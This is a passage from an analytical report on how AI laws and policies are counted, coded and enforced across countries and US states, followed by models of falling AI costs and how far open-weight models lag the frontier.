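For federal regulations, Stanford HAI searches the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for the same phrase. It found 25 AI-related regulations in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025, with 28 of the 2025 total coming from the president's office. The count includes measures that remove rules as well as those that add them, so the similar totals for 2024 and 2025 don't show that federal policy changed direction. The 2025 list includes both President Trump's January order telling agencies to suspend or rescind Biden-era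 AI measures and an export-control rule from the same month that his administration withdrew in May.

### National strategies

The AI Index draws on work by Oxford Insights, a consultancy that rates how ready governments are to use AI, for its data on national AI strategies. The index counts a country as having a strategy once its government has published one, and puts countries still drafting one in a separate category. Stanford HAI warns that the data show what governments intend to do, not whether they have done it.

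More than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. Recent additions include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica, and the Tashkent Times also lists Uzbekistan and Zambia. Mexico and South Africa were still preparing theirs.

Poorer countries' share of new national AI strategies can rise even if they publish no more than before. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index* (2024) found that half of the year's new or announced strategies came from low- and lower-middle-income countries, but the total had fallen, mainly because richer countries were publishing fewer. Suppose richer countries publish 16 strategies in one year and four in another, while poorer countries publish four in both. The poorer countries' share rises from 20% to 50%. The share alone therefore can't show that strategies are spreading, though the list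 of countries new to publishing them does.

### How many AI laws did American states pass in 2025?

Stanford HAI counts a record 150 state AI laws in 2025, up from 131 in 2024, 49 in 2023 and fewer than 10 in 2020. California passed 20 of the 150, Texas 12 and New York 10. Since 2016, California has passed 62, while Missouri and Rhode Island have passed none.

Stanford HAI counts state AI laws by searching all 50 state legislatures' websites for "artificial intelligence" and including laws whose final version contains the phrase. It also adds laws from the tracker of MultiState, a firm that monitors state legislation, even if they don't contain the phrase. Unlike the national series, the state series appears continuous. The state totals add up to 265 laws in the 2025 edition and 416 in the 2026 edition, and the difference of 151 is almost exactly the number reported for 2025.

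Other compilers define AI laws differently. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 laws from 1,208 bills. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) gives New York University's count of 159, which excludes 37 laws on data centres. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, found 73 by late October 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI.

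The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) also tracks state AI bills. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) draws on NCSL's tracker and reports over 1,000 bills in 2025. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), 589 of the bills NCSL tracked concerned the private sector.

| Compiler | Bills, 2025 | Laws, 2025 |
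|---|---|---|
| New York University | Not reported | 159 |
| AI Index | Not reported | 150 |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 |
| Transparency Coalition, to late October | Nearly 600 | 73 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, to October | 210 | 20 |
| NCSL | Over 1,000 | Not reported |

MultiState's total is seven times the Future of Privacy Forum's, and its own breakdown explains most of the gap:

| MultiState's category | Laws | Example |
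|---|---|---|
| No mandates | 27 | Mississippi's AI study task force |
| Mandates only on government | 22 | California police must disclose AI use in reports |
| Deepfakes | 67 | Bans on creating or sharing them |
| Mandates on private developers or users of AI | 28 | California's safety law for frontier models |

The Future of Privacy Forum leaves out bills that set up task forces, update criminal codes, support workforce training or mention AI only in passing. It also excludes most rules for government because it focuses on industry. Removing MultiState's first three categories cuts its final total from 144 laws to 28, only eight more than the Forum's 20. Timing probably explains part of the remaining difference, because the Forum published in October and MultiState's count was still rising after *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 136 laws in November. The two organizations may also have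 classified some narrow rules for single industries differently.

Trackers with similar totals can show different growth rates. The AI Index's count of state AI laws rose by 15% between 2024 and 2025, while MultiState's rose by 45%, from 99 to 144. The Index had 32 more laws than MultiState in 2024 but only six more in 2025. The Index's count had more than doubled the year before, so it shows state lawmaking slowing down, while MultiState's shows it speeding up. Because the Index includes laws from MultiState's list, their similar totals for 2025 only weakly confirm each other.

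### Laws about something else

A keyword search also finds laws that have little to do with AI. One of the Massachusetts laws that Stanford HAI counted for 2024 provides $1.26 billion for the state's computer systems and broadband, of which $25 million, or 2%, is for AI. A New York law on the list requires social media companies to publish their terms of service. France's entry for 2024 includes a 2021 law that merged two media regulators, because an amendment later allowed the new regulator to use AI to detect piracy.

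The same search can miss laws that regulate AI under another name, such as "automated decision system" or "facial recognition". CAID (2026), which runs its own tracker of state legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills in Colorado since 2021. AI is the main subject of 38 of them, and 13 of those became law. The AI Index counts 11 Colorado laws since 2016, fewer than the 13 in CAID's narrower category. Missed synonyms are a plausible cause of the difference, although CAID's data also run slightly later, into early 2026.

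Large laws cause undercounting as well. The annual US defence authorisation act can contain many AI provisions that members of Congress first proposed as separate bills, but it counts as a single law.

### What share of bills becomes law?

According to MultiState, 11.9% of state AI bills became law in 2025, down from 15.6% (99 of 634) in 2024. The 2025 rate was 9.5% in the Future of Privacy Forum's narrower set of bills. Congress passed four AI laws in 2024, equal to 1.8% of the AI bills proposed there that year.

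Enactment rates vary widely by state and topic. AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* reports that Texas enacted more than a quarter of the 41 bills it considered in the five most common areas, while New York considered 76 and passed relatively few. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* reports that six of 13 employment bills had become law, compared with two of 31 bills on generative AI transparency.

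These rates understate how often a proposal succeeds. In many states, supporters introduce the same text in both chambers, and only one version can become law. New York's law on frontier AI safety, for example, began as an Assembly bill and a Senate bill, so a tracker that lists both records a success rate of 50%. Supporters also reintroduce failed proposals. California's governor vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill in 2024, and a revised version became law in 2025, which counts as two bills and one law even though the senator eventually succeeded.

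The legislative calendar also affects the rate. MultiState notes that most states have two-year sessions that start in odd-numbered years, and a bill still pending at the end of the first year can often pass in the second. If legislators introduce 1,000 bills and pass 100 in the first year, then introduce 600 more and pass 150 in the second, the annual rate rises from 10% to 25%, even though some of those 150 bills were introduced in the first year.

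| Method | Calculation | Enactment rate |
|---|---|---|
| First year alone | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Second year, new bills only | 150 / 600 | 25% |
| Second year, including 900 held-over bills | 150 / 1,500 | 10% |
| Whole session | 250 / 1,600 | 15.6% |

The session rate is the most meaningful because it counts every bill once, after the bill has had until the end of the session to pass. In most states, 2024 was the second year of a session and 2025 was the first, so the fall from 15.6% to 11.9% may reflect the legislative calendar. It doesn't show that legislators became more reluctant to pass AI bills.

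### The 2026 sessions

Two trackers gave very different totals for the AI bills before state legislatures in March 2026. NCSL counted over 800 in 44 states and Washington, D.C., according to the Free State Foundation. MultiState counted 1,561 in 45 states, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Bills held over from 2025 probably explain much of the gap, because a tracker that includes them starts the year with hundreds of bills. MultiState also covers related subjects such as autonomous vehicles and facial recognition. If its March total includes held-over bills, comparing it with the 1,208 for 2025 would exaggerate the growth in new proposals.

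Babwah Brennen counts 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The laws came from 29 states, compared with 39 a year earlier. Babwah Brennen suggests that federal efforts to block state AI laws, including an executive order in December 2025, may have reduced the number of states passing them.

Another explanation is that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. By the AI Index's count, those four states enacted 31 AI laws in 2025, and their sessions had all ended by July. Subtracting 31 from the 121 leaves about 90 for the other 46 states, so their 109 laws in 2026 would be an increase of about a fifth. The calculation is rough because it mixes two trackers' definitions, but the apparent decline probably comes from comparing an even year with an odd one. The four states are also among the ten missing in 2026.

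The subjects of the laws also changed. States considered more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and enacted 14 laws. Only California and New York had passed such laws in 2025.

States enacted 38 AI laws after 1 July in 2025. If they enacted the same number after 1 July in 2026, that year's total would be 147, below the record of 159. New York University's centre publishes its full-year count each December.

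### Regulations, orders and administrative measures

A count of national statutes leaves out some of the most important AI rules. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) compares five early attempts to regulate AI: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, China's interim measures for generative AI services, and bills in Canada and Brazil. None of the five would add to the AI Index's count of national laws for 2016 to 2024, because the EU act is not a national law, the American order and the Chinese measures did not come from a legislature, and the Canadian and Brazilian bills had not passed.

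The EU's absence distorts the ranking most. The AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, but Stanford HAI excluded laws from bodies above the national level in the 2025 edition. The 2026 ranking also omits the EU, even though the EU is a member of the G20. The ranking therefore lists five AI laws for Germany and 25 for the US, without showing that German companies must also follow the AI Act. Italy's count rose by one in 2025 when it passed a law to complement the act. If the other 26 members did the same, their combined count would rise by 26, even if the new laws mostly assigned existing duties to national agencies.

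The opposite problem arises in the United States, where states do much of the lawmaking. Adding the states' 416 laws to the 25 federal ones would raise the American total to 441. But each state law applies in only one state, and many of the 416 cover the same subject. If 30 states each ban the same kind of deepfake, the count rises by 30, while a single national ban would raise it by one.

Stanford HAI counts one AI law for China, the same number as for Argentina, but its timeline for 2025 also includes mandatory Chinese rules for labelling AI-generated content. Chinese regulators issue many of the country's AI rules as administrative measures, so the number of statutes is a poor guide to how much China regulates AI.

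Broader databases include more of these instruments but group very different kinds together. The OECD's policy database, OECD.AI, lists more than 1,000 national initiatives, and a research grant or advisory council can have its own entry alongside a binding regulation. It also relies heavily on information from governments, so countries that report more diligently can look more active. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* records activity, including inquiries, resolutions and working groups, in 68 countries, whereas the AI Index's 2025 edition found AI laws in only 39. The *Global AI Legislation Tracker* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is useful for looking up a country's main laws, but it doesn't aim to include every initiative or country, so adding up its entries wouldn't give a full count.

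### One broad law against twenty narrow ones

Ranking countries by the number of AI laws they pass can give the opposite order from ranking them by the number of duties those laws create. Suppose Country A passes one law that covers 12 sectors, including banking, health care and education. In each sector, companies that use AI must test their systems, keep records, tell customers, report serious incidents and let people appeal decisions. Country B passes 20 laws, each of which creates one duty in one sector, such as requiring health insurers to disclose their use of AI.

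| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 1 | 20 |
| Sectors per law | 12 | 1 |
| Duties per sector in each law | 5 | 1 |
| Total duties, counted by sector | 60 | 20 |

Country A has one AI law that imposes 60 duties on companies, while Country B has 20 narrow laws that impose one duty each. Country B therefore leads on the number of laws, even though it imposes a third as many duties. A count of duties doesn't depend on how a legislature divides its rules among laws. If Country B merged its 20 laws into a single code, its count of laws would fall to one while its companies' duties stayed the same. Counting duties is still imperfect, because it gives a strict, well-enforced duty the same weight as a token one.

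## Measuring what AI policies require and whether they are enforced

To find out what AI laws require, researchers have to read them and record their contents in a standard form. AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is one of the main collections built this way. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and researchers at Purdue University launched it in July 2024.

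### How AGORA codes documents

AGORA covers laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal with AI "directly and substantively", as Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. This criterion avoids the two main errors of a keyword search, because it excludes bills that mention AI only in the preamble and can include bills on algorithmic decision-making that never use the words "artificial intelligence". It also excludes general laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but official guidance on applying that act to AI is in scope.

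A coder reads each document and decides which of 77 codes apply. The codes cover the risks a document governs, the harms it aims to prevent, its methods (such as funding or evaluation), its incentives for compliance (such as fines) and the sectors it concerns. A second coder then reviews the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the first. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, coders now work through most documents section by section. A language model drafts the summaries, but people still assign the codes.

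Two separate pairs of coders coded the same 21 documents to test whether the results depend on who does the coding. Arnold and colleagues report agreement of 91.4 on one measure and 0.83 on another. The first appears to be the plain percentage of matching decisions, since its lowest value for any code, 71.4, is 15 out of 21 expressed as a percentage.

Agreement of 91% is high partly because most of the 77 codes don't apply to most documents. The average document has about ten codes, and two pairs who each picked ten at random would agree on 77% of decisions. Agreement of 91% still leaves six or seven disagreements per document. If both pairs applied about ten codes, they shared about seven, and each had about three that the other lacked. The coding is reliable enough to show broad patterns across hundreds of documents, but not to settle what a single law does.

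### What Congress has enacted

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 documents from laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 come from the annual defence authorisation acts, which AGORA splits into separate provisions, and 36 come from 19 other laws. Congress passed five defence acts in that period, so the 147 documents represent about 24 laws. Splitting large acts avoids undercounting them, but AGORA's totals therefore can't be compared with counts of laws.

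In the second part of the series, the Emerging Technology Observatory finds that most of the documents commission studies, fund research or training, order evaluations, bring experts together or call for more policy documents. Very few set performance requirements for AI systems or create new institutions. Incentives for compliance were so rare that the series leaves them out. Congress has mostly told the government to learn about AI and use it, and has required little of AI companies.

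Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union found more than 400 state bills and more than 100 congressional bills that would set up AI task forces, according to Tech Policy Press' *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*.

Broad codes can also mislead. One of the Observatory's examples of an evaluation is a 2024 provision that directs the Pentagon to streamline how it sets requirements for new equipment, including quick checks on whether commercial products meet military needs. The passage the Observatory quotes doesn't mention AI. A reader who knew only that "evaluation" was a common code might wrongly conclude that Congress had ordered safety tests of AI models.

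### Do counts and coded measures agree?

Coding policy documents by hand is slow. AGORA gained 67 documents in the four months to June 2026, or about 17 a month, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026). American states alone were enacting about 18 AI laws a month, by New York University's count. AGORA aims to cover all federal AI laws and bills since 2020, but its coverage of states and other countries is still patchy.

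Researchers at MIT have therefore used a language model to code AGORA's documents at scale. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, as CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used the results in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, which covers 684 proposed and enacted federal documents. For each of 24 risks, the model recorded whether a document omitted the risk, mentioned it briefly or set out detailed measures against it. Readers can therefore compare how many documents mention a risk with how many set out detailed measures against it.

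| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Share with detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
| Competitive pressure to cut corners | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 44% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |

Counting mentions can be very misleading about a single risk. The same number of documents mention toxic content and environmental harm, but eight times as many contain detailed measures against toxic content as against environmental harm. Across all 24 risks, the two counts give nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Some of this agreement is automatic, because every document with detailed measures also counts as a mention. The number of mentions is a fair guide to which risks get the most federal attention,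 but a poor guide to how much the documents would do about them.

Counts may be less reliable for measuring trends. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) examines 9,821 company annual reports and finds that mentions of AI risk rose steeply, but substantive disclosures barely grew, and their share in 2025 was 4.3%. The same could happen with bills if legislators copied standard wording about AI into more of them.

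*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of 49 policy documents, warns that ranking documents by how many passages they have about harm could put an advisory report above a bill that gives injured people a remedy.

Using a language model to code documents introduces its own errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to record coverage where there is little. A note in its *MIT AI Governance Map*, based on data from March 2026, says the model misapplied the "governance failure" category, so that risk's high ranking in the map is unreliable. Governance failure also has the most documents with detailed measures in the study by Hung and colleagues. Their instructions to the model exclude general descriptions of governance structures, which should help, but according to the map, a systematic validation study is still under way.

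The choice of scoring scale can also affect the result. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies from 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks, giving a 3 only to those that include enforcement. The average was 0.64. A law that scored 3 on one risk and 0 on the other 28 would average only 0.1, so the low figure partly reflects how narrow most policies are.

Simple counts have advantages over all of these methods. Anyone can repeat a keyword search, its errors are easy to understand, and the results can be ready within days. By contrast, Hung and colleagues published their analysis in September 2026, almost eight months after their data ended.

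Trackers would often do better to combine the methods by counting every bill and having people code a random sample. If coders read 100 of the 1,208 state AI bills that MultiState counted for 2025 and found that 20 put duties on companies, the true share would probably be within eight percentage points of 20%.

### Scores for readiness and for responsible AI

Country indexes combine many indicators into one score. The best-known one, Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, mainly measures how far governments in 195 countries can "harness AI to benefit the public". The latest edition has 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026).

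The index covers AI rules mainly in its governance group, and it counts voluntary programmes as an alternative to laws. The United States ranks first without a comprehensive federal AI law, so a high rank is not evidence of strict regulation.

Changes in rank are hard to interpret because Oxford Insights redesigned the index. The previous edition used 40 indicators and measured only how ready governments were to use AI in public services. China's rise from 23rd to 8th between the two editions therefore doesn't show that it overtook 15 countries in a year. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence about China's abilities, and think its true position is probably higher.

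Rankings also depend on how the index weights its indicators. The 2024 edition weighted all indicators and groups equally, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. The latest edition appears to weight its six groups unequally, judging by the Philippines' scores in BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025). The country scored 84.5 for policy capacity and 70.8 for governance, but 48.1 for infrastructure and 42.5 for development and diffusion.

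| Weighting | Philippines' total score |
|---|---|
| All six groups equal | 62.0 |
| Policy capacity and governance count double | 65.9 |
| Infrastructure and development and diffusion count double | 57.8 |
| Published score | 57.8 |

The third weighting reproduces the published score, but many others would too, so the match doesn't prove that the index uses this formula. The choice of weights moves the total by eight points, while only a quarter of a point separates the Philippines from Egypt, which ranks 51st with 57.5. Other countries' scores would also change, so the effect on rank could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt has a perfect score for policy capacity, so Egypt would share first place if the index measured nothing else.

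The Global Index on Responsible AI is closer to a measure of regulation because it focuses on human rights. For the first edition, in 2024, 160 researchers collected evidence from 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*. They graded human rights, governance and capacity, and looked at both official frameworks and what governments and other organisations did. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024) lists as its first conclusion that "AI governance does not translate into responsible AI".

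The second edition, released in July 2026, compares 135 countries. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that the edition found laws, strategies and international commitments spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools needed to protect people. This supports measuring laws and enforcement separately, which a single total score can't do. A contributor to *Responsible AI. 2024* (2024), who had built an index before, compared making any such index to a "sausage factory".

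### The EU AI Act: deadlines met and postponed

Coding a policy's text, even perfectly, doesn't show when its duties start to apply. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024, then postponed some of the most demanding parts in 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The current dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

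| Provision | Original date | Current date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | February 2025 | None |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 | None |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | August 2026 | August 2026 | None |
| National test environments for new AI systems | August 2026 | August 2027 | 12 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
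| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the act. The European Commission asked two standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and they missed both dates. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice, which doesn't provide the same legal presumption.

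Besides postponing the rules for high-risk systems, the amendment simplifies some duties for smaller organisations and bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Raposo (2026), who considers the act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. The timetable partly supports this, because the high-risk rules are still due to apply, but a company that sells hiring software gets 16 more months before they do.

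A count of laws would add the amendment as one more AI law, even though its largest immediate effect was to reduce the number of duties in force. Coding the text of the laws would also miss much of this reduction, because a postponed duty usually keeps the same wording. A better measure would be a list of each duty and the date it starts to apply, updated after every amendment.

Appointing regulators is another early sign of implementation. Member states had to name their national authorities by August 2025, and difficulty setting up national oversight was one reason for the amendment. Even after it is appointed, an authority can do little without technical staff.

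Fines and court cases will take longer to become informative. Duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could fine the companies that make them, and general enforcement began only in August 2026. Investigations often take years, so a lack of large fines by December 2026 would be weak evidence of lax enforcement. In later years, few fines could mean either that companies comply or that regulators aren't looking for violations. Counts of inspections and complaints would help distinguish between these explanations.

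### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a frontier-model safety law that took effect in January 2026, is simpler. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and release a report with each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Outsiders can check a company's website to see whether it has met the first two requirements, so compliance is much easier to track than under most AI laws.

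It is easier to check whether a company published a safety plan than whether its AI is safe. A company can publish a vague plan on time, so a 100% compliance rate would not show that any company had reduced a risk. Someone would still have to read the plans and compare them with what the companies did.

A yes-or-no code for fines also leaves out differences in their size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. Under the EU act, the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the European maximum is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

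From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it learns about, without naming companies. If the number rises, models may be causing more incidents, or developers may be reporting a larger share of them. Comparing the summaries with incidents that journalists and outside researchers uncover would give a rough idea of how many go unreported.

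## Forecasting when a capability becomes cheap and widely used

Even when AI can already do a task, few buyers would pay $50,000 for it, but many might pay $500. A price trend gives a rough date for that drop. Widespread use usually takes longer, because buyers also need models they can rely on and time to reorganise their work.

### From a price trend to a date

Let C₀ be the cost of the task today, C* the cost at which many buyers would pay for it, and F the annual factor of decline. After t years the task costs C₀ divided by F to the power t. Setting this equal to C* and solving for t gives the waiting time:

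t = ln(C₀ / C*) / ln F

For a fall from $50,000 to $500, C₀ / C* is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6.

| Annual factor | Years until the task costs $500 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 1.7 | 8.7 |

The factors of 5 and 10 are the ends of the range in *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate a factor of roughly 3 for better algorithms alone. The factor of 1.7 is the recent rate of the market-wide index in *The Price of Intelligence*. The formula works only for tasks that some system can already do, so it can't predict when a new ability will first appear.

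Uncertainty about F makes the date very uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval for F is 2.4 to 11.5, which puts the date 1.9 to 5.3 years away, with a central estimate of 2.8 years. The forecast is more likely to be far too early than far too late, because a low F lengthens the wait by more than a high F shortens it. On SWE-bench Verified, the interval is 0.7 to 32. The wait for software work could be as short as 1.3 years, or the cost of the task might never fall to $500, because costs are rising if F is below 1.

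Errors in the starting cost affect the forecast less than errors in the rate of price decline. If the task really costs $100,000 today, twice the assumed figure, the wait grows by one halving time, or about five months if prices fall by a factor of 5 a year. Assuming a factor of 5 when the true one is 3 makes the forecast 16 months too early.

F can also change. If the cost falls fivefold in the first year and each later fall is half as large as the previous one on a log scale, the cost falls by a factor of 2.2 in the second year, 1.5 in the third and so on. The product of these factors approaches 25, so the task never costs less than $2,000.

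### What can stop a price from falling

Much of the past decline in prices came from small models matching the scores of older, larger ones. If an ability requires a model of some minimum size, these savings will end once buyers are using the smallest model that works. Further savings will then have to come from running that model more efficiently. If cheaper hardware were the only source of savings, at the factor of 1.43 a year assumed in *The Price of Progress*, another tenfold fall in price would take more than six years.

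Small models tuned to benchmarks may also fail more often on real work. If a firm tries a cheap model first and sends the one case in five that it fails to a model 20 times as expensive, the firm pays an average of five times the cheap model's price per case.

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and scarcity can offset part of the efficiency gains. If better software alone would cut a task's cost to a third each year, but chip rents rose by 48% a year, as they did in the year to November 2026, the cost would only halve each year. The wait for the $500 task would grow from 4.2 years to 6.5.

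Developers also choose what to charge and whom to serve. OpenAI raised its price per token with GPT-5.2, and some companies hold back models they consider dangerous. The Chinese developer Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Buyers also have costs besides inference. If a person has to check each result at a cost of $300, inference must fall to $200 for the whole task to cost $500. At a factor of 5, this takes 3.4 years instead of 2.9. If the check costs $500 or more, no fall in the price of inference is enough.

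### Do smaller developers catch up?

Falling costs also affect who can build a model with a given ability. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) treat a model's performance as a function of how much its developer spends on training compute. Cheaper hardware provides more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each calculation.

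These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper to reach, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and they let a given budget buy a better model (the performance effect). If training a model with some ability costs $100 million today and the cost falls fourfold a year, a developer with $6 million can match it in about two years and one with $100,000 in about five. But after two years, $100 million buys a model that would have cost $1.6 billion at the start. The biggest spenders therefore reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, while older abilities spread to everyone else.

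A fourfold annual fall in the cost of reaching a given capability is realistic. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. For recent models, Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold a year, not including savings from cheaper hardware.

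The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. The leaders have increased their spending fastest and keep many of their methods secret, which widens their lead. But when a leader releases a model's weights, others get its capabilities without paying to train it.

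Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the lead eventually shrinks even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially. They measure performance by loss, which is a model's average error when it predicts the next token of a text. Loss L depends on the amount of training computation C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

An error of 1.7 would remain no matter how much computing was used. Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30% of the error above 1.7, so each successive increase brings a smaller improvement.

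The paper compares a small developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that also starts at $1,000 but increases its budget by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8. The equation gives these results:

| Year | Leader's budget | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
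| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage over the small developer peaks after about 3.3 years, then shrinks even though the leader outspends the small developer by a growing margin. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the peak comes after about ten years. People who only want to run models catch up faster. If running costs fall tenfold, the same budget pays for running a model ten times larger, which would normally take about 100 times as much compute to train.

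The result that a $1,000 model could nearly match a $195 billion one is hard to believe, and it depends on two assumptions about what models learn. The first is that models learn from a fixed body of human text, so they have less and less left to learn. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach skills that text doesn't contain, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model applies to these methods. This is a serious limitation in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning.

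The other assumption is that a small difference in loss means a small difference in usefulness. This is plausible for sorting invoices, where further improvement adds little once a model is good enough. Pilz and colleagues agree that smaller developers can catch up on tasks with such a ceiling. In a contest, however, a slightly better model may win most of the time. Both papers make this point, so they differ mainly on how many valuable tasks have a ceiling.

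*Meek Models* gives mixed evidence on whether cheaper models are catching up with the best ones. The best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came much closer to the overall leaders on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But in the paper's comparison by model size, the gap looked constant or even growing. The best models also have little room left to improve on MMLU-Pro. In Epoch AI's data, the top score rose only from 84% in December 2024 to 87% in August 2025, so cheaper models could catch up on the test without catching up in general ability.

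### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model with its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

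The four-month estimate of the lag is generous to open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older leader in just 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap in the index was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

The true lag may be longer still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that uses 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch's index also leaves out the stronger models that leading companies have but haven't released.

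The slight increase in the lag since 2025 doesn't refute *Meek Models*, because the leading open-weight developers are not small, although they do seem to use much less computing than the frontier developers. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index, against GPT-5's 150, less than six months after GPT-5's release. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they would account for a factor of only 2.3 of the elevenfold difference over that period. Distillation from stronger models could explain some of the rest, but Epoch labels its computing estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

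Models that run on a home computer lag further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the frontier with open models that fit on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The lag was 6 to 7 months on three benchmark measures and 12 months in Chatbot Arena. This is another sign that small models look better on benchmarks than in use. The estimate is still Epoch's latest for consumer cards, so it doesn't cover 2026 models.

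Memory limits what such a card can run, because the card has to hold both the model's weights and working data that grows with the length of the text. Epoch estimates that an RTX 5090 can hold a compressed model of about 40 billion parameters if the text is no longer than 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, which some reasoning models average per answer, the working data takes up more than twice as much memory and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. A home user may therefore have to choose between a larger model and longer reasoning.

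Small models' Arena ratings were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. The gap was 79 points in August 2025, so it would close around May 2027 if both trends continued in a straight line. Small models probably won't be as capable as frontier models by then. If voters stop noticing differences between good answers, the ratings can converge while harder work still requires a larger model.

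| Models compared with the frontier | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
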